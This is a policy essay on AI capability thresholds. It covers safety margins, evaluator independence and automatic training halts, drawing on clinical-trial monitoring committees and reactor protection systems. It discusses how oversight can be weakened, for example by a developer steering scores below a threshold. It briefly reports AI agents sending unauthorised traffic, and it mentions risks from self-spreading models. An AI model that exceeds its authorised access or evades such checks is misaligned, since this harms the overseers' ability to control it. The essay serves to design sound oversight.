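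A sudden increase in the growth rate is more dangerous than steady fast growth. Suppose the developer assumes a doubling time of four months, but it has fallen to two. If the measurement and elicitation errors are as large as the developer allowed for, a model measured at 0.22L is really at 0.5L. It then grows fourfold during the delay and reaches 2L. The allowances for measurement and elicitation are already used up, so they cannot absorb this growth. The developer would need either a separate allowance for faster growth or a rule that shortens the interval between tests when progress speeds up.

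The growth rate of AI capability is easier to establish than its level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in the human completion times affect METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks affects the estimated growth rate more than these errors do. When METR expanded its task suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

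An error in the human times matters only if the developer defines L in real hours of expert work. If the developer sets L from scores on the same tasks, the error shifts the limit and the reading together and largely cancels out.

The assumed measurement factor of 1.5 is lenient. It matches the spread that METR found when it analysed Claude Opus 4.6's results with different reasonable methods. But the usual confidence interval, which reflects the choice of tasks, is closer to a factor of two. A factor of two would lower the threshold to 0.17L, which would be reached about 10.3 months before the limit.

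A fixed factor may also represent more progress at some points on the scale than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that the step from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length. The hypothetical developer's multiplication is therefore more defensible for tasks of several hours than for very short ones.

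The elicitation factor has the weakest support. METR's November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives some sense of how large the factor might be. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes using its own scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, the estimate was below an hour, although the tasks were not exactly the same. A tester who had tried only the Codex scaffold would have underestimated the model's time horizon by a factor of more than 2.5.

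Other corrections can also raise the estimate. Removing seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours and 28 minutes, and counting successes obtained by cheating raised it to 3 hours and 50 minutes. METR warned that the first correction was biased because METR had looked for faulty tasks only among those the model failed.

### A real margin

The same evaluation is the closest real counterpart to the hypothetical developer's calculation. METR wanted to know whether further development over the next six months could make OpenAI's models dangerous. It repeatedly resampled its tasks and results, and for each sample calculated the model's time horizon and how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models were growing. It also assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model about 60 days before the release. METR then projected each sample forward to April 2026 and took the 97.5th percentile,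 a time horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes, as its worst case.

METR compared this with 20 hours, which it still considered too low for catastrophic risk from automated AI research or from models that spread and maintain themselves without human control. It concluded that continued development posed a low risk if the trend held. However, it could not rule out a break in the trend, and it relied on several unverified assurances from OpenAI, including that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

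Multiplying 2 hours and 42 minutes by the hypothetical developer's factor of 4.5 gives about 12 hours. This is close to METR's result partly by coincidence, because METR projected further ahead and made no separate allowance for elicitation.

By March 2026, a month before the forecast date, METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was just under 12 hours, close to its worst-case figure. The forecast covered only OpenAI's models, so this does not contradict it, but it shows that the worst case was less remote than it may have sounded.

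The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 also shows how much the definition of the test matters. It fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes when METR left out publicly available tasks. With L at 40 hours, the hypothetical developer would have halted if it had used all the tasks but continued if it had used only the private ones.

In mid-2026, METR trusted its suite up to 16 hours. A limit of 40 hours is beyond that range, but the threshold of 8 hours and 53 minutes is within it. A large margin can therefore make a trigger easier to read. This advantage disappears as the limit rises. For an L of 160 hours, about a working month, the threshold is nearly 36 hours, which is also outside the range. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

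### The price of false halts

A cautious threshold produces false halts, in which the reading crosses the threshold but the model's true level has not. If each check has a 5 percent chance of a false halt, ten independent checks have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one, as would ten independent looks at the data in a clinical trial. The hypothetical developer would run ten checks in 20 months.

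In practice, the checks would not be independent. METR reports that its measurement errors for different models are highly correlated, because much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite. If ten checks shared all their error, the chance of a false halt would stay close to 5 percent. But for the same reason, a suite that underestimates one model will probably underestimate its successors too.

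The chance of a false halt also rises as a model approaches the threshold. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the reading is too high by a factor of 1.5 or more. A model that would score 0.15L without measurement error has a 5 percent chance of triggering a halt, while one at 0.20L has about a one-in-three chance. A false halt at 0.20L does less harm, because that model would have reached the threshold in under three weeks anyway.

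A confirmation test makes false halts rarer. If two independent tests must agree before a halt, and each has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the chance of a false halt falls to 0.25 percent per check and about 2.5 percent over ten checks. But if each test misses a dangerous model 10 percent of the time, the developer misses one 19 percent of the time. Reactor engineers face the same trade-off when a shutdown requires two channels to trip.

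The second test should therefore be more thorough than the first, with different tasks, better tools and more attempts. If it clears only 1 percent of dangerous models, the overall chance of a miss is about 11 percent. The developer should also pause at the first crossing instead of waiting for confirmation. If confirmation takes two weeks, false alarms would delay it by an average of one week in total over the ten checks.

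A clinical trial with ten interim looks at its data would divide its allowed error rate among them. The developer could do the same with false halts, allowing about a 0.5 percent chance at each check to keep the total near 5 percent. For the model at 0.15L, this would mean raising the threshold from 0.22L to 0.28L, which would shorten the margin by about six weeks.

Strict early looks are safer in a trial than in AI development because the treatment stays the same, whereas a developer that misses a crossing will face a more capable model at the next check. Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false halt but give the developer more opportunities to catch a dangerous model, so error spending would control the less serious mistake while making the more serious one more likely. The developer can still borrow from error spending by setting the dates of the checks and the number of false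 halts it is prepared to accept in advance.

Staged levels are a better way to reduce the downside of the margin. The hypothetical developer could set a warning level at 0.11L, one doubling below the threshold, and give any model that reaches it a full evaluation and monthly tests. This would shorten the delay from four months to three, so the developer could raise the halt threshold to 0.26L with the same protection. A false warning would require some extra testing but would not interrupt training.

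### Margins in European and company policy

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that covers the most advanced models. Developers that sign it commit to defining measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must apply these tiers with a safety margin that takes account of three kinds of uncertainty:

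- changes in the source of the risk, such as improvements in capability after the assessment;
- limitations of the assessment, such as weak elicitation or the poor accuracy of similar assessments in the past;
- failures of safeguards, for example when people get around them.

The hypothetical developer's factors cover the first two but omit the third because L describes a model without safeguards. If a developer set a higher limit because it assumed its safeguards would work, it would need a further allowance in case they failed.

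The Code also includes staged testing. Developers run lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as a date or an amount of training compute, and do a deeper assessment if the results show that one is needed. They may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable, and must also act if they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable.

The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but does not specify its size. A developer could choose 0.9L or 0.2L if it justified the choice to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market. It would also have to describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. One such condition for the hypothetical developer would be a doubling time shorter than four months. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers also decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but must do so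 before deciding whether to deploy.

Companies' own policies were less specific when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from established high-risk industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and eight of the 12 scored 10 percent or less on setting numerical capability thresholds. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. The scores measure written commitments, not what the companies do, and several companies have since revised their policies.

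### Where the limit comes from

The margin sets the distance between the threshold and L, but someone still has to justify L. One way is to start with an acceptable probability of harm, as regulators do in other industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the US aviation figure of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. UK regulators consider a nuclear plant's risk to a member of the public unacceptable if the annual chance of death is above 1 in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if it is below 1 in a million.

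Koessler and colleagues saw several advantages in probabilistic thresholds for AI. The thresholds concern harm directly, let a developer treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently, and make it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate. But they give the company a reason to produce a low estimate. The main objection was the shortage of incident data, which participants at the Paris summit also raised. Estimates would therefore depend heavily on models and expert opinion.

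The objection is strong, but engineers in nuclear power and aviation get their figures by combining the failure rates of individual parts, as the NRC's study of reactor protection systems did. Counting disasters alone would require about three billion flight-hours without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that an aircraft fails less than once in a billion hours. AI developers also lack failure rates for the steps that lead from a model's answer to an attack, and they have no tested account of how the steps combine.

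Suppose a developer decides that its model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the annual chance of a mass-casualty attack. If it expects one serious attempt a year, the model may raise the chance that an attempt succeeds by 1 in 10,000. With ten attempts a year, the allowance falls to 1 in 100,000, and with one attempt a decade, it rises to 1 in 1,000. The acceptable amount of help therefore varies a hundredfold across this range of attempt rates. Experiments could not detect any of these increases. The wet-lab trial of novices was designed to detect a difference of about 22 percentage points, and in only a few of the steps.

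Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) draw a different conclusion from the lack of agreed thresholds. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that it has allowed AI companies to decide how much risk the public should bear. The paper deals mainly with military systems and critical infrastructure, and they argue that AI systems in these uses should meet thresholds like those established for nuclear power. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper bound for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, similar to the risks of everyday life. He thought that technologists in a democracy should estimate risks and let others decide whether to accept them.

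Their argument about who should choose the number does not depend on how well anyone can estimate the risk. A legislature could set a risk tolerance tomorrow, but developers would still struggle to show that their models met it. Existing industries also have no single figure to copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

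Koessler and colleagues recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Similarly, regulators use probabilities of death to judge whether a reactor is safe enough, but the trip responds to neutron flux. For AI, a probabilistic estimate can expose the assumptions behind L and show which matter most, but it is too uncertain to trigger a halt.

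The hypothetical developer therefore bases its first clause on capability: "We will test the model every two months on the named task set, with the tools, budget and number of attempts fixed in advance. If its time horizon reaches 0.11L, we will begin a full evaluation and switch to monthly tests. If it reaches 0.22L, or if a scheduled test gives no valid result, we will halt training."

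## Deciding who reads the measure and who can order the halt

In the hypothetical developer's first clause, one company runs the test, reads the score and stops its own training run. It could follow the wording exactly and still train past the limit, for example by testing with a weaker scaffold or by accepting a low score from a botched test. An independent reader would make this harder, but independence can mean four things:

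- independent data: the reader gets the figures without relying on the people whose project is at stake;
- independent judgement: the reader gains nothing from a particular answer;
- independent money: nobody who dislikes the answer can cut off the reader's income;
- independent power to stop: the reader can halt the activity even if the people running it want to continue.

| Independence of | Trial with a DMC | Reactor | AI developers in late 2026 |
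|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A separate statistician prepares the results and the sponsor stays blind | Protection channels still work if a control system fails | The developer runs most tests and controls outside access |
| Judgement | Outside members declare their conflicts | Engineers fix the setpoint in advance | Employees make most judgements and outsiders review some |
| Money | The sponsor normally pays the members | The owner pays for the equipment, and compulsory fees fund the regulator | Some evaluators refuse payment but need the developer's computers |
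| Power to stop | The committee recommends and the sponsor decides | The circuit acts, and operators or the NRC can also order a shutdown | Executives decide and the board can overrule them |

### How a data monitoring committee works

In 1967 a committee under the biostatistician Bernard Greenberg advised the US National Heart Institute on running large trials across many hospitals. The Greenberg Report called for a way to end such trials early, and proposed that the institute do so only on the advice of outside consultants. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) first applied the idea to heart trials. Companies widely adopted it in the 1990s, according to the FDA.

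*Recommendations for data monitoring committees from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative* (Calis, Archdeacon and colleagues, 2017) describes good practice, based on a survey of 143 committee members and organisers, focus groups and an expert meeting. The sponsor and the committee agree a charter before the first patient enrols. It covers who sits on the committee, when it meets, when the data arrive and how it reaches a recommendation. Calis and colleagues want the charter to be short and flexible, because nobody can foresee every problem a trial will raise. The protocol and the statistical plan are the documents that people must follow strictly.

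A committee needs at least one clinician who knows the disease and one biostatistician, and its chair should have served on such a committee before. Members declare any new conflicts of interest at every meeting. Conflicts can be intellectual as well as financial, since a scientist who has spent years defending a theory may read weak results too favorably. People who previously served the same sponsor on a different treatment usually only have to disclose it. If every past connection disqualified people, few experts would remain, and demand for members already seems to exceed supply.

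The sponsor's representatives can attend the open session of a committee meeting, which covers the trial's progress using only blinded data. After they leave, the committee reviews the results by treatment group with a statistician from a separate analysis centre. The centre receives all the data from the start of the trial, and the sponsor must not use its contract to limit what the centre analyses. If the committee needed the sponsor's approval for an extra analysis of heart attacks, the request alone would reveal that it was worried about them. For the same reason, the committee can hold an unscheduled meeting without telling the sponsor.

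Members of the data monitoring committee seek consensus and generally avoid voting. They send their recommendation to a steering committee or a group of senior managers with authority to act, and withhold it from the team that runs the trial day to day. If the recommendation is to continue, the sponsor learns very little about the results.

### What keeping the sponsor blind achieves

Nobody has randomly assigned trials to have a monitoring committee or not, so the evidence on how well committees work comes from non-randomized comparisons and individual cases. In 1987 Green, Fleming and O'Fallon compared trials from two US cancer research groups. One group showed interim results only to a monitoring committee, while the other shared them with its investigators. Enrolment declined more often in the trials with shared results, and some of those trials ended early without a clear answer.

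A leak in 2015 ended a trial of Contrave, a weight-loss drug, before it had collected all its planned data. The drug's maker, Orexigen, published interim results when the trial had recorded a quarter of the heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths it was designed to count. There had been 35 in the drug group and 59 in the placebo group, which looked like strong protection. The trial's leaders stopped it because the disclosure had compromised it. In 2016, Nissen, Wolski and colleagues reported the results at the halfway point, when the totals were 90 and 102. Between the two reports, the drug group had 55 events and the placebo group 43. By the rough formula used earlier for CAST, z fell from 2.5 to 0.9, so anyone who had acted on the first results would have acted mostly on luck.

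A committee that reports to someone besides the sponsor can also correct the sponsor in public. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79 percent effective in a US trial. The monitoring board, convened by the NIH, had seen later cases and told the company and the government that the announcement might be based on outdated data. The government published the concern within a day, and later that week the company revised the figure to 76 percent. The difference was small, but a board that answered only to AstraZeneca would have had more trouble making its concern public.

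### Where the committee's independence ends

The sponsor sets up the committee, usually chooses its members and normally pays them. The FDA strongly recommends a committee when patients risk death or serious illness, but its regulations require one only for certain emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent.

The committee cannot stop the trial itself, but a sponsor that continued after a warning of excess deaths would have to answer to ethics committees, regulators and eventually courts. The sponsor would also need the regulator's approval to sell the drug. Committee members are typically professors or doctors with salaries from elsewhere, so losing the sponsor's fee would hurt them little. An AI developer that set up an advisory committee would not face the outside pressures that push a trial sponsor to follow the committee's advice.

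### Separate wiring in a reactor

Reactor engineers apply the same caution to instruments. Criterion 22 of the general design criteria in US nuclear regulations (10 CFR 50, Appendix A) requires designers to ensure that accidents, natural events and ordinary maintenance do not disable a protection system's redundant channels together. Where practical, designers must also use channels that work on different principles.

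Criterion 24 covers separating protection systems from control systems. A control system runs the plant from minute to minute, while the protection system trips it. Suppose both use the same instrument to measure the water in a steam generator, where heat from the reactor boils water for the turbine. If the instrument fails and reads too high, the control system cuts the water supply. The real level drops, but the instrument still shows plenty of water, so its channel does not signal a trip. The same fault has created the danger and disabled one of the channels that should detect it.

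If the plant has three channels and needs two votes to trip, a second failure elsewhere leaves only one working channel, and the reactor does not trip automatically on low water. With four channels, two still work, which is enough to trip the reactor. Criterion 24 allows designers to share instruments only if the protection system still meets all its requirements after a shared instrument fails. Designers can send a signal from protection to control through an isolating device, which stops an electrical fault in the control system from reaching the protection system.

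An AI developer creates the same kind of link when it uses one set of tests both to guide training and to decide when to halt. If it trains a model to refuse questions about viruses and then measures the model's knowledge with similar questions, the score falls even though the model may still have the knowledge. Keeping the halt tests out of training is one of the easiest reactor features to copy, because it takes little effort and doesn't require an outside organisation.

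The NRC also stations inspectors at operating plants and requires the owners to give them offices and immediate access. The inspectors cannot operate the plant, but the NRC can order it to shut down. It did so at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987, after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. Fees from the companies it licenses cover most of the NRC's budget, but a plant owner that dislikes an inspector's findings can't withhold the money.

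### Who reads the results at OpenAI and Anthropic

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group appointed by OpenAI's leadership reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do. The chief executive or their delegate makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The group is advisory, like a DMC, but its members work for the company whose product they are judging.

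Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer coordinates the company's safety policy across departments. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took over the role in October 2024. Under the policy at the time, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough for the company to proceed, then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic (2026), the trust's members hold no equity in the company and are independent of its managers and investors.

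*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the trust can appoint a majority of Anthropic's directors, while the founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. The trust could therefore stop a model through directors who could overrule or replace the chief executive. OpenAI's board used a power of this kind in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman. Employees revolted, investors objected, and Altman was back within four days. Most of the directors responsible for the dismissal then left. The episode showed that a formal power may have little effect when staff and investors oppose its use, although the dispute was not about a capability threshold.

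In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) describes the pressure on the people at Anthropic who read the results. Karnofsky joined the company full-time in January 2025, advised the Responsible Scaling Officer and led the rewriting of the policy. The old version would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, even if its competitors carried on. Karnofsky expected this to damage the company badly and benefit the public little. To Karnofsky, there seemed to be "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, though Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had actually made unreasonable calls.

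The account is credible partly because it is awkward for Anthropic. But Karnofsky also offered it as a reason for the new policy, which drops the implied commitment to pause, and people who feel such pressure are bad judges of whether it changed their conclusions. A drug company manager who had seen the interim results could sincerely say that the money spent on the drug had not affected their judgment, but blinding means nobody has to rely on the manager's word.

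Karnofsky argued that a company can assess risk honestly more easily when it has not tied excessive consequences to particular answers. That is probably true, but lowering the consequences also removes the halt. Clinical trials keep the consequences and have people who do not bear them read the data. Doing the same at Anthropic would relieve the pressure on its assessors, but its executives would still have a reason to weaken the threshold or end the arrangement.

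### A reading close to the line

In 2026 an outside reader disagreed with Anthropic about a real threshold. In its public August risk report, the company said that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

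METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An estimate of 1.97, with any realistic error, gives no good reason to think the true figure is below two. If the burden of proof lay with the developer, as it does in the hypothetical rule, the estimate would count as a crossing.

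In its May review of Anthropic's February report, METR had also found that the summary of the staff survey counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests. An outside reader who can take measurements is therefore more useful than one who only checks the developer's reasoning.

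### What the September promises produced

In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier developers called for slower AI progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, set out what such access would require. Its conditions included that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer, can speak directly to its board, and have funding that would continue after an unwelcome finding.

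Anthropic moved first, reporting on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. Accenture had formed a business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, which seems hard to reconcile with the forum's condition on other business. METR's team has six people, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

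Anthropic can still redact what METR publishes. Before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered. For the earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review, but it redacted nothing. Deeper access has given METR better evidence, but outsiders must now take more of its conclusions on trust. The public trusts a DMC in much the same way while a trial is running, except that the full results normally appear later.

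OpenAI's programme is narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, with access that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as scoped. Transluce agreed to a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

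Transluce's terms make it independent of OpenAI in some respects but not others. It takes no payment, keeps editorial control and can report which of its access requests OpenAI refused. It can also take concerns directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive its full, unredacted findings. But OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, decides on each request for further access and can ask it to remove non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though one of these may be the model closest to a threshold.

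Conversations with employees are restricted too. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can still reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

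None of the published terms gives an evaluator the power to stop a model. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. The programmes have made data and judgement more independent at both developers, but executives still decide whether to halt.

### A supervisor the developer cannot dismiss

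*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding the missing power to stop. All participating developers would pay into one fund, and an independent body would use it to employ supervisors inside each company. A concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the board and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to stop would not report to the chief executive, and the developer could not dismiss that person.

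The supervisor could block a short, published list of actions: starting a training run above a set amount of compute, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting AI agents work outside a sealed test environment. The hypothetical developer would need a longer list, because its rule halts a run already under way.

Pooling the money would help, since no company could punish an unwelcome finding by withholding a fee. The NRC's compulsory fees work on the same principle. But a developer may have more influence through access than through money. Transluce accepts no payment and still needs OpenAI's agreement to do a fuller assessment in 2027. A professor who loses a seat on a DMC can return to other work, but an organisation that exists to evaluate frontier models cannot do much without access to them. Any contract should therefore protect the evaluator's pay and its access for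 a fixed term.

Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a developer facing a costly stop could withdraw from the contract, restructure, or move the work to another country. They think lasting oversight will need a law. To avoid penalising the first company to sign, they would have the stops on training and release take effect only once a set number of developers had joined. The independent body does not yet exist, and for now the researchers ask developers only to publish who holds which powers. Three of the researchers disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may benefit if companies adopt the idea.

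A supervisor may also fail to use the power. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. A supervisor who has only personal judgement to rely on will hesitate to halt a project worth billions. The decision is easier if the contract limits the power to a few defined events, such as a score above the threshold. A developer is more likely to accept a narrow power, because it can work out beforehand when the supervisor could use it.

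### Why an evaluator cannot keep a committee's distance

A clinical trial's protocol fixes the form of the data before the trial begins. Hospitals record the deaths, the analysis centre receives the records on schedule, and the committee can count them without the sponsor's help. An AI capability score exists only after someone runs the test, which requires the model, suitable tools and a great deal of computing power. The developer's staff often know best how to get good performance from the model.

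A developer can lower a model's score by supplying a poor scaffold or too little compute, whereas a drug company can't lower the number of deaths in a trial by withholding help. An evaluator who works without the developer's help may get a score that is too low, but one who accepts that help depends on the company whose model is being tested.

Distance also makes it harder to see what happens during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. Even inside the company, someone must have the job of interpreting the evidence. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. At the hypothetical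 developer's growth rate, a model's capability would rise by about 40 percent in those two months.

A developer's staff use its model every day, so they can't be as blind to its behavior as Pfizer was to the deaths, but they can be blind to the official test. If an outside evaluator keeps the tasks private, engineers can't train on them. The evaluator can also withhold the exact score and tell the training team only to continue, test more often or halt, so that nobody can steer the model to just below the halt threshold. The secrecy will be imperfect, because the developer could run similar tests of its own, and the tasks may appear in its computer logs unless the evaluator uses a separate system.

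The best protection against an unhelpful developer is in the first clause, which halts training if a scheduled test gives no valid result. As long as the developer decides what counts as valid, it can overlook a test's flaws. If the evaluator decides, withholding tools or compute leads to a halt, so the developer has a strong reason to cooperate. This would give the evaluator considerable power, so the contract should list the grounds for rejecting a test, such as missing tools, too little compute or signs that the model had seen the tasks.

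Disagreements need a time limit as well. If appeals added a month to the hypothetical developer's four-month delay, its threshold would have to fall from 0.22L to 0.19L. It would be better to halt first and hear the appeal while training is paused. For trials that move too fast for ordinary committee meetings, the FDA similarly suggests pausing before each dose increase so that the committee can catch up.

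A second evaluator would guard against the first one's mistakes if it used different tasks and tools. Two organisations with the same task suite could make the same mistake, just as two reactor channels with the same faulty part could fail in the same way. There may not be enough qualified people yet to staff a second evaluator. METR already assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so an error in its methods could affect results at both companies. The hypothetical developer starts with one evaluator and adds a second clause: "An outside evaluator will hold the task set, keep it from our staff, run each test and decide, on grounds listed in its contract, whether the result is valid. We will supply the tools, computing power and staff time it needs. A fund we do not control will pay the evaluator, and we cannot dismiss it or withdraw its access before its fixed term ends. Within a month of each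 test date, it will report the score to our board and tell the training team only whether to continue, test monthly or halt. Either the evaluator or the board can order a halt under this rule, and no executive can overrule the order."

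## Deciding whether the halt is automatic

The hypothetical developer's second clause lets the evaluator or the board order a halt, but an order has no effect until somebody carries it out. If the evaluator reports a crossing on a Friday evening and the engineer who controls the training cluster thinks the report is wrong, the model may still be training on Monday. The developer therefore has to decide how much of the halt should happen without anyone's agreement.

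### From advice to a halt nobody can prevent

Stopping rules differ in what happens if a reading crosses the boundary and nobody acts. Under an advisory rule, the activity continues. Under a default halt, it stops at a deadline unless someone has justified continuing. Under an automatic halt, it stops without any further decision, and in the strictest form nobody can prevent it.

| Kind of halt | If nobody acts | Who can keep the activity going | Example |
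|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | It continues | Whoever runs it | A DMC's recommendation to a sponsor |
| Default halt | It stops at a deadline | Someone who justifies continuing in time | A pause before each dose increase until the committee clears the next dose |
| Automatic halt | It stops at once | Nobody | A reactor trip |

A DMC belongs near the advice end, though a sponsor that ignored a warning would have to answer to regulators. Applied Clinical Trials, a trade magazine, describes two cases that show how much freedom this leaves. The CHARM programme tested candesartan in patients with chronic heart failure. At the fourth interim analysis, deaths were 24 percent lower with the drug, which met the stopping criterion the investigators had written beforehand. The committee decided to continue the trials anyway, and the final difference was 9 percent.

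In October 2003, the committee for ASCOT, a trial of blood pressure drugs, suggested stopping because more patients had died on atenolol than on amlodipine. The investigators thought the gap might close and continued for another 14 months, then stopped at once when an analysis showed that mortality was 24 percent higher with atenolol. Ignoring the committee's advice left patients on the worse drug for more than a year, whereas ignoring the boundary in CHARM prevented an exaggerated claim.

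### Why medicine keeps judgement

The best-known defence of a committee's judgement comes from AML12, a UK Medical Research Council (MRC) trial in acute myeloid leukaemia that randomly assigned patients to four or five courses of chemotherapy. The committee reviewed the results twice in 1998, first with 340 patients and then with 480. *Be sceptical about unexpected large apparent treatment effects* (Wheatley and Clayton, 2003) gives the hazard ratios at those reviews as 0.47 and 0.55, with P values of 0.003 and 0.002. The fifth course seemed to cut the death rate roughly in half.

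The committee did not believe that one more course could do so much, and it let the trial continue. With 1,078 patients, the trial no longer showed a benefit (hazard ratio 1.09, 95 percent confidence interval 0.87 to 1.37). If the committee had stopped the trial in 1998, doctors would probably have started giving young patients a toxic fifth course that did not help them.

Wheatley and Clayton concluded that committees should not use fixed stopping rules based on a P value. Their figures support a narrower conclusion. The two P values correspond to z-values of about 3.0 and 3.1, and the widths of the confidence intervals imply roughly 65 deaths at the first review, 110 at the second and 300 at the end. If 300 deaths count as the full trial, an O'Brien-Fleming boundary would have required a z-value of about 4.4 at the first review and 3.3 at the second. A Haybittle-Peto boundary would have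 required a P value of 0.001. An automatic rule using either boundary would have let AML12 continue, as the committee did, but one using Pocock's boundary would have stopped it at the first review.

The protocol could even have included the committee's scepticism. The statisticians could have assumed beforehand that the true hazard ratio had a 95 percent chance of lying between 0.75 and 1.34, a generous range for one extra course of treatment. Combining that assumption with the second review's data moves the estimate from 0.55 to about 0.79, with a range that just reaches 1.00 (no effect). Under a rule that required a clear benefit before stopping, the trial would have continued.

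Neither a rule nor the committee could have explained the result. Wheatley and Clayton looked for a cause, such as a change in the kind of patients enrolled, and found none, so they attributed the early benefit to chance. Chance would then have to explain a large reversal, because for the overall hazard ratio to rise from 0.55 to 1.09, deaths after the second review must have gone against the fifth course at a ratio of about 1.6. The committee was right to doubt the result, though it may have been right for a reason that nobody has identified.

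AML12 is also a case that people retell because the committee turned out to be right. Applied Clinical Trials describes another, a trial of the sepsis drug tifacogin, in which a 10-point survival advantage among 722 patients disappeared by the time there were 1,754. Both committees resisted an early claim of benefit, where the main risk of waiting is delay. A committee that waits for more evidence of harm, as the investigators did in ASCOT, risks its patients' lives.

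### The aducanumab trials

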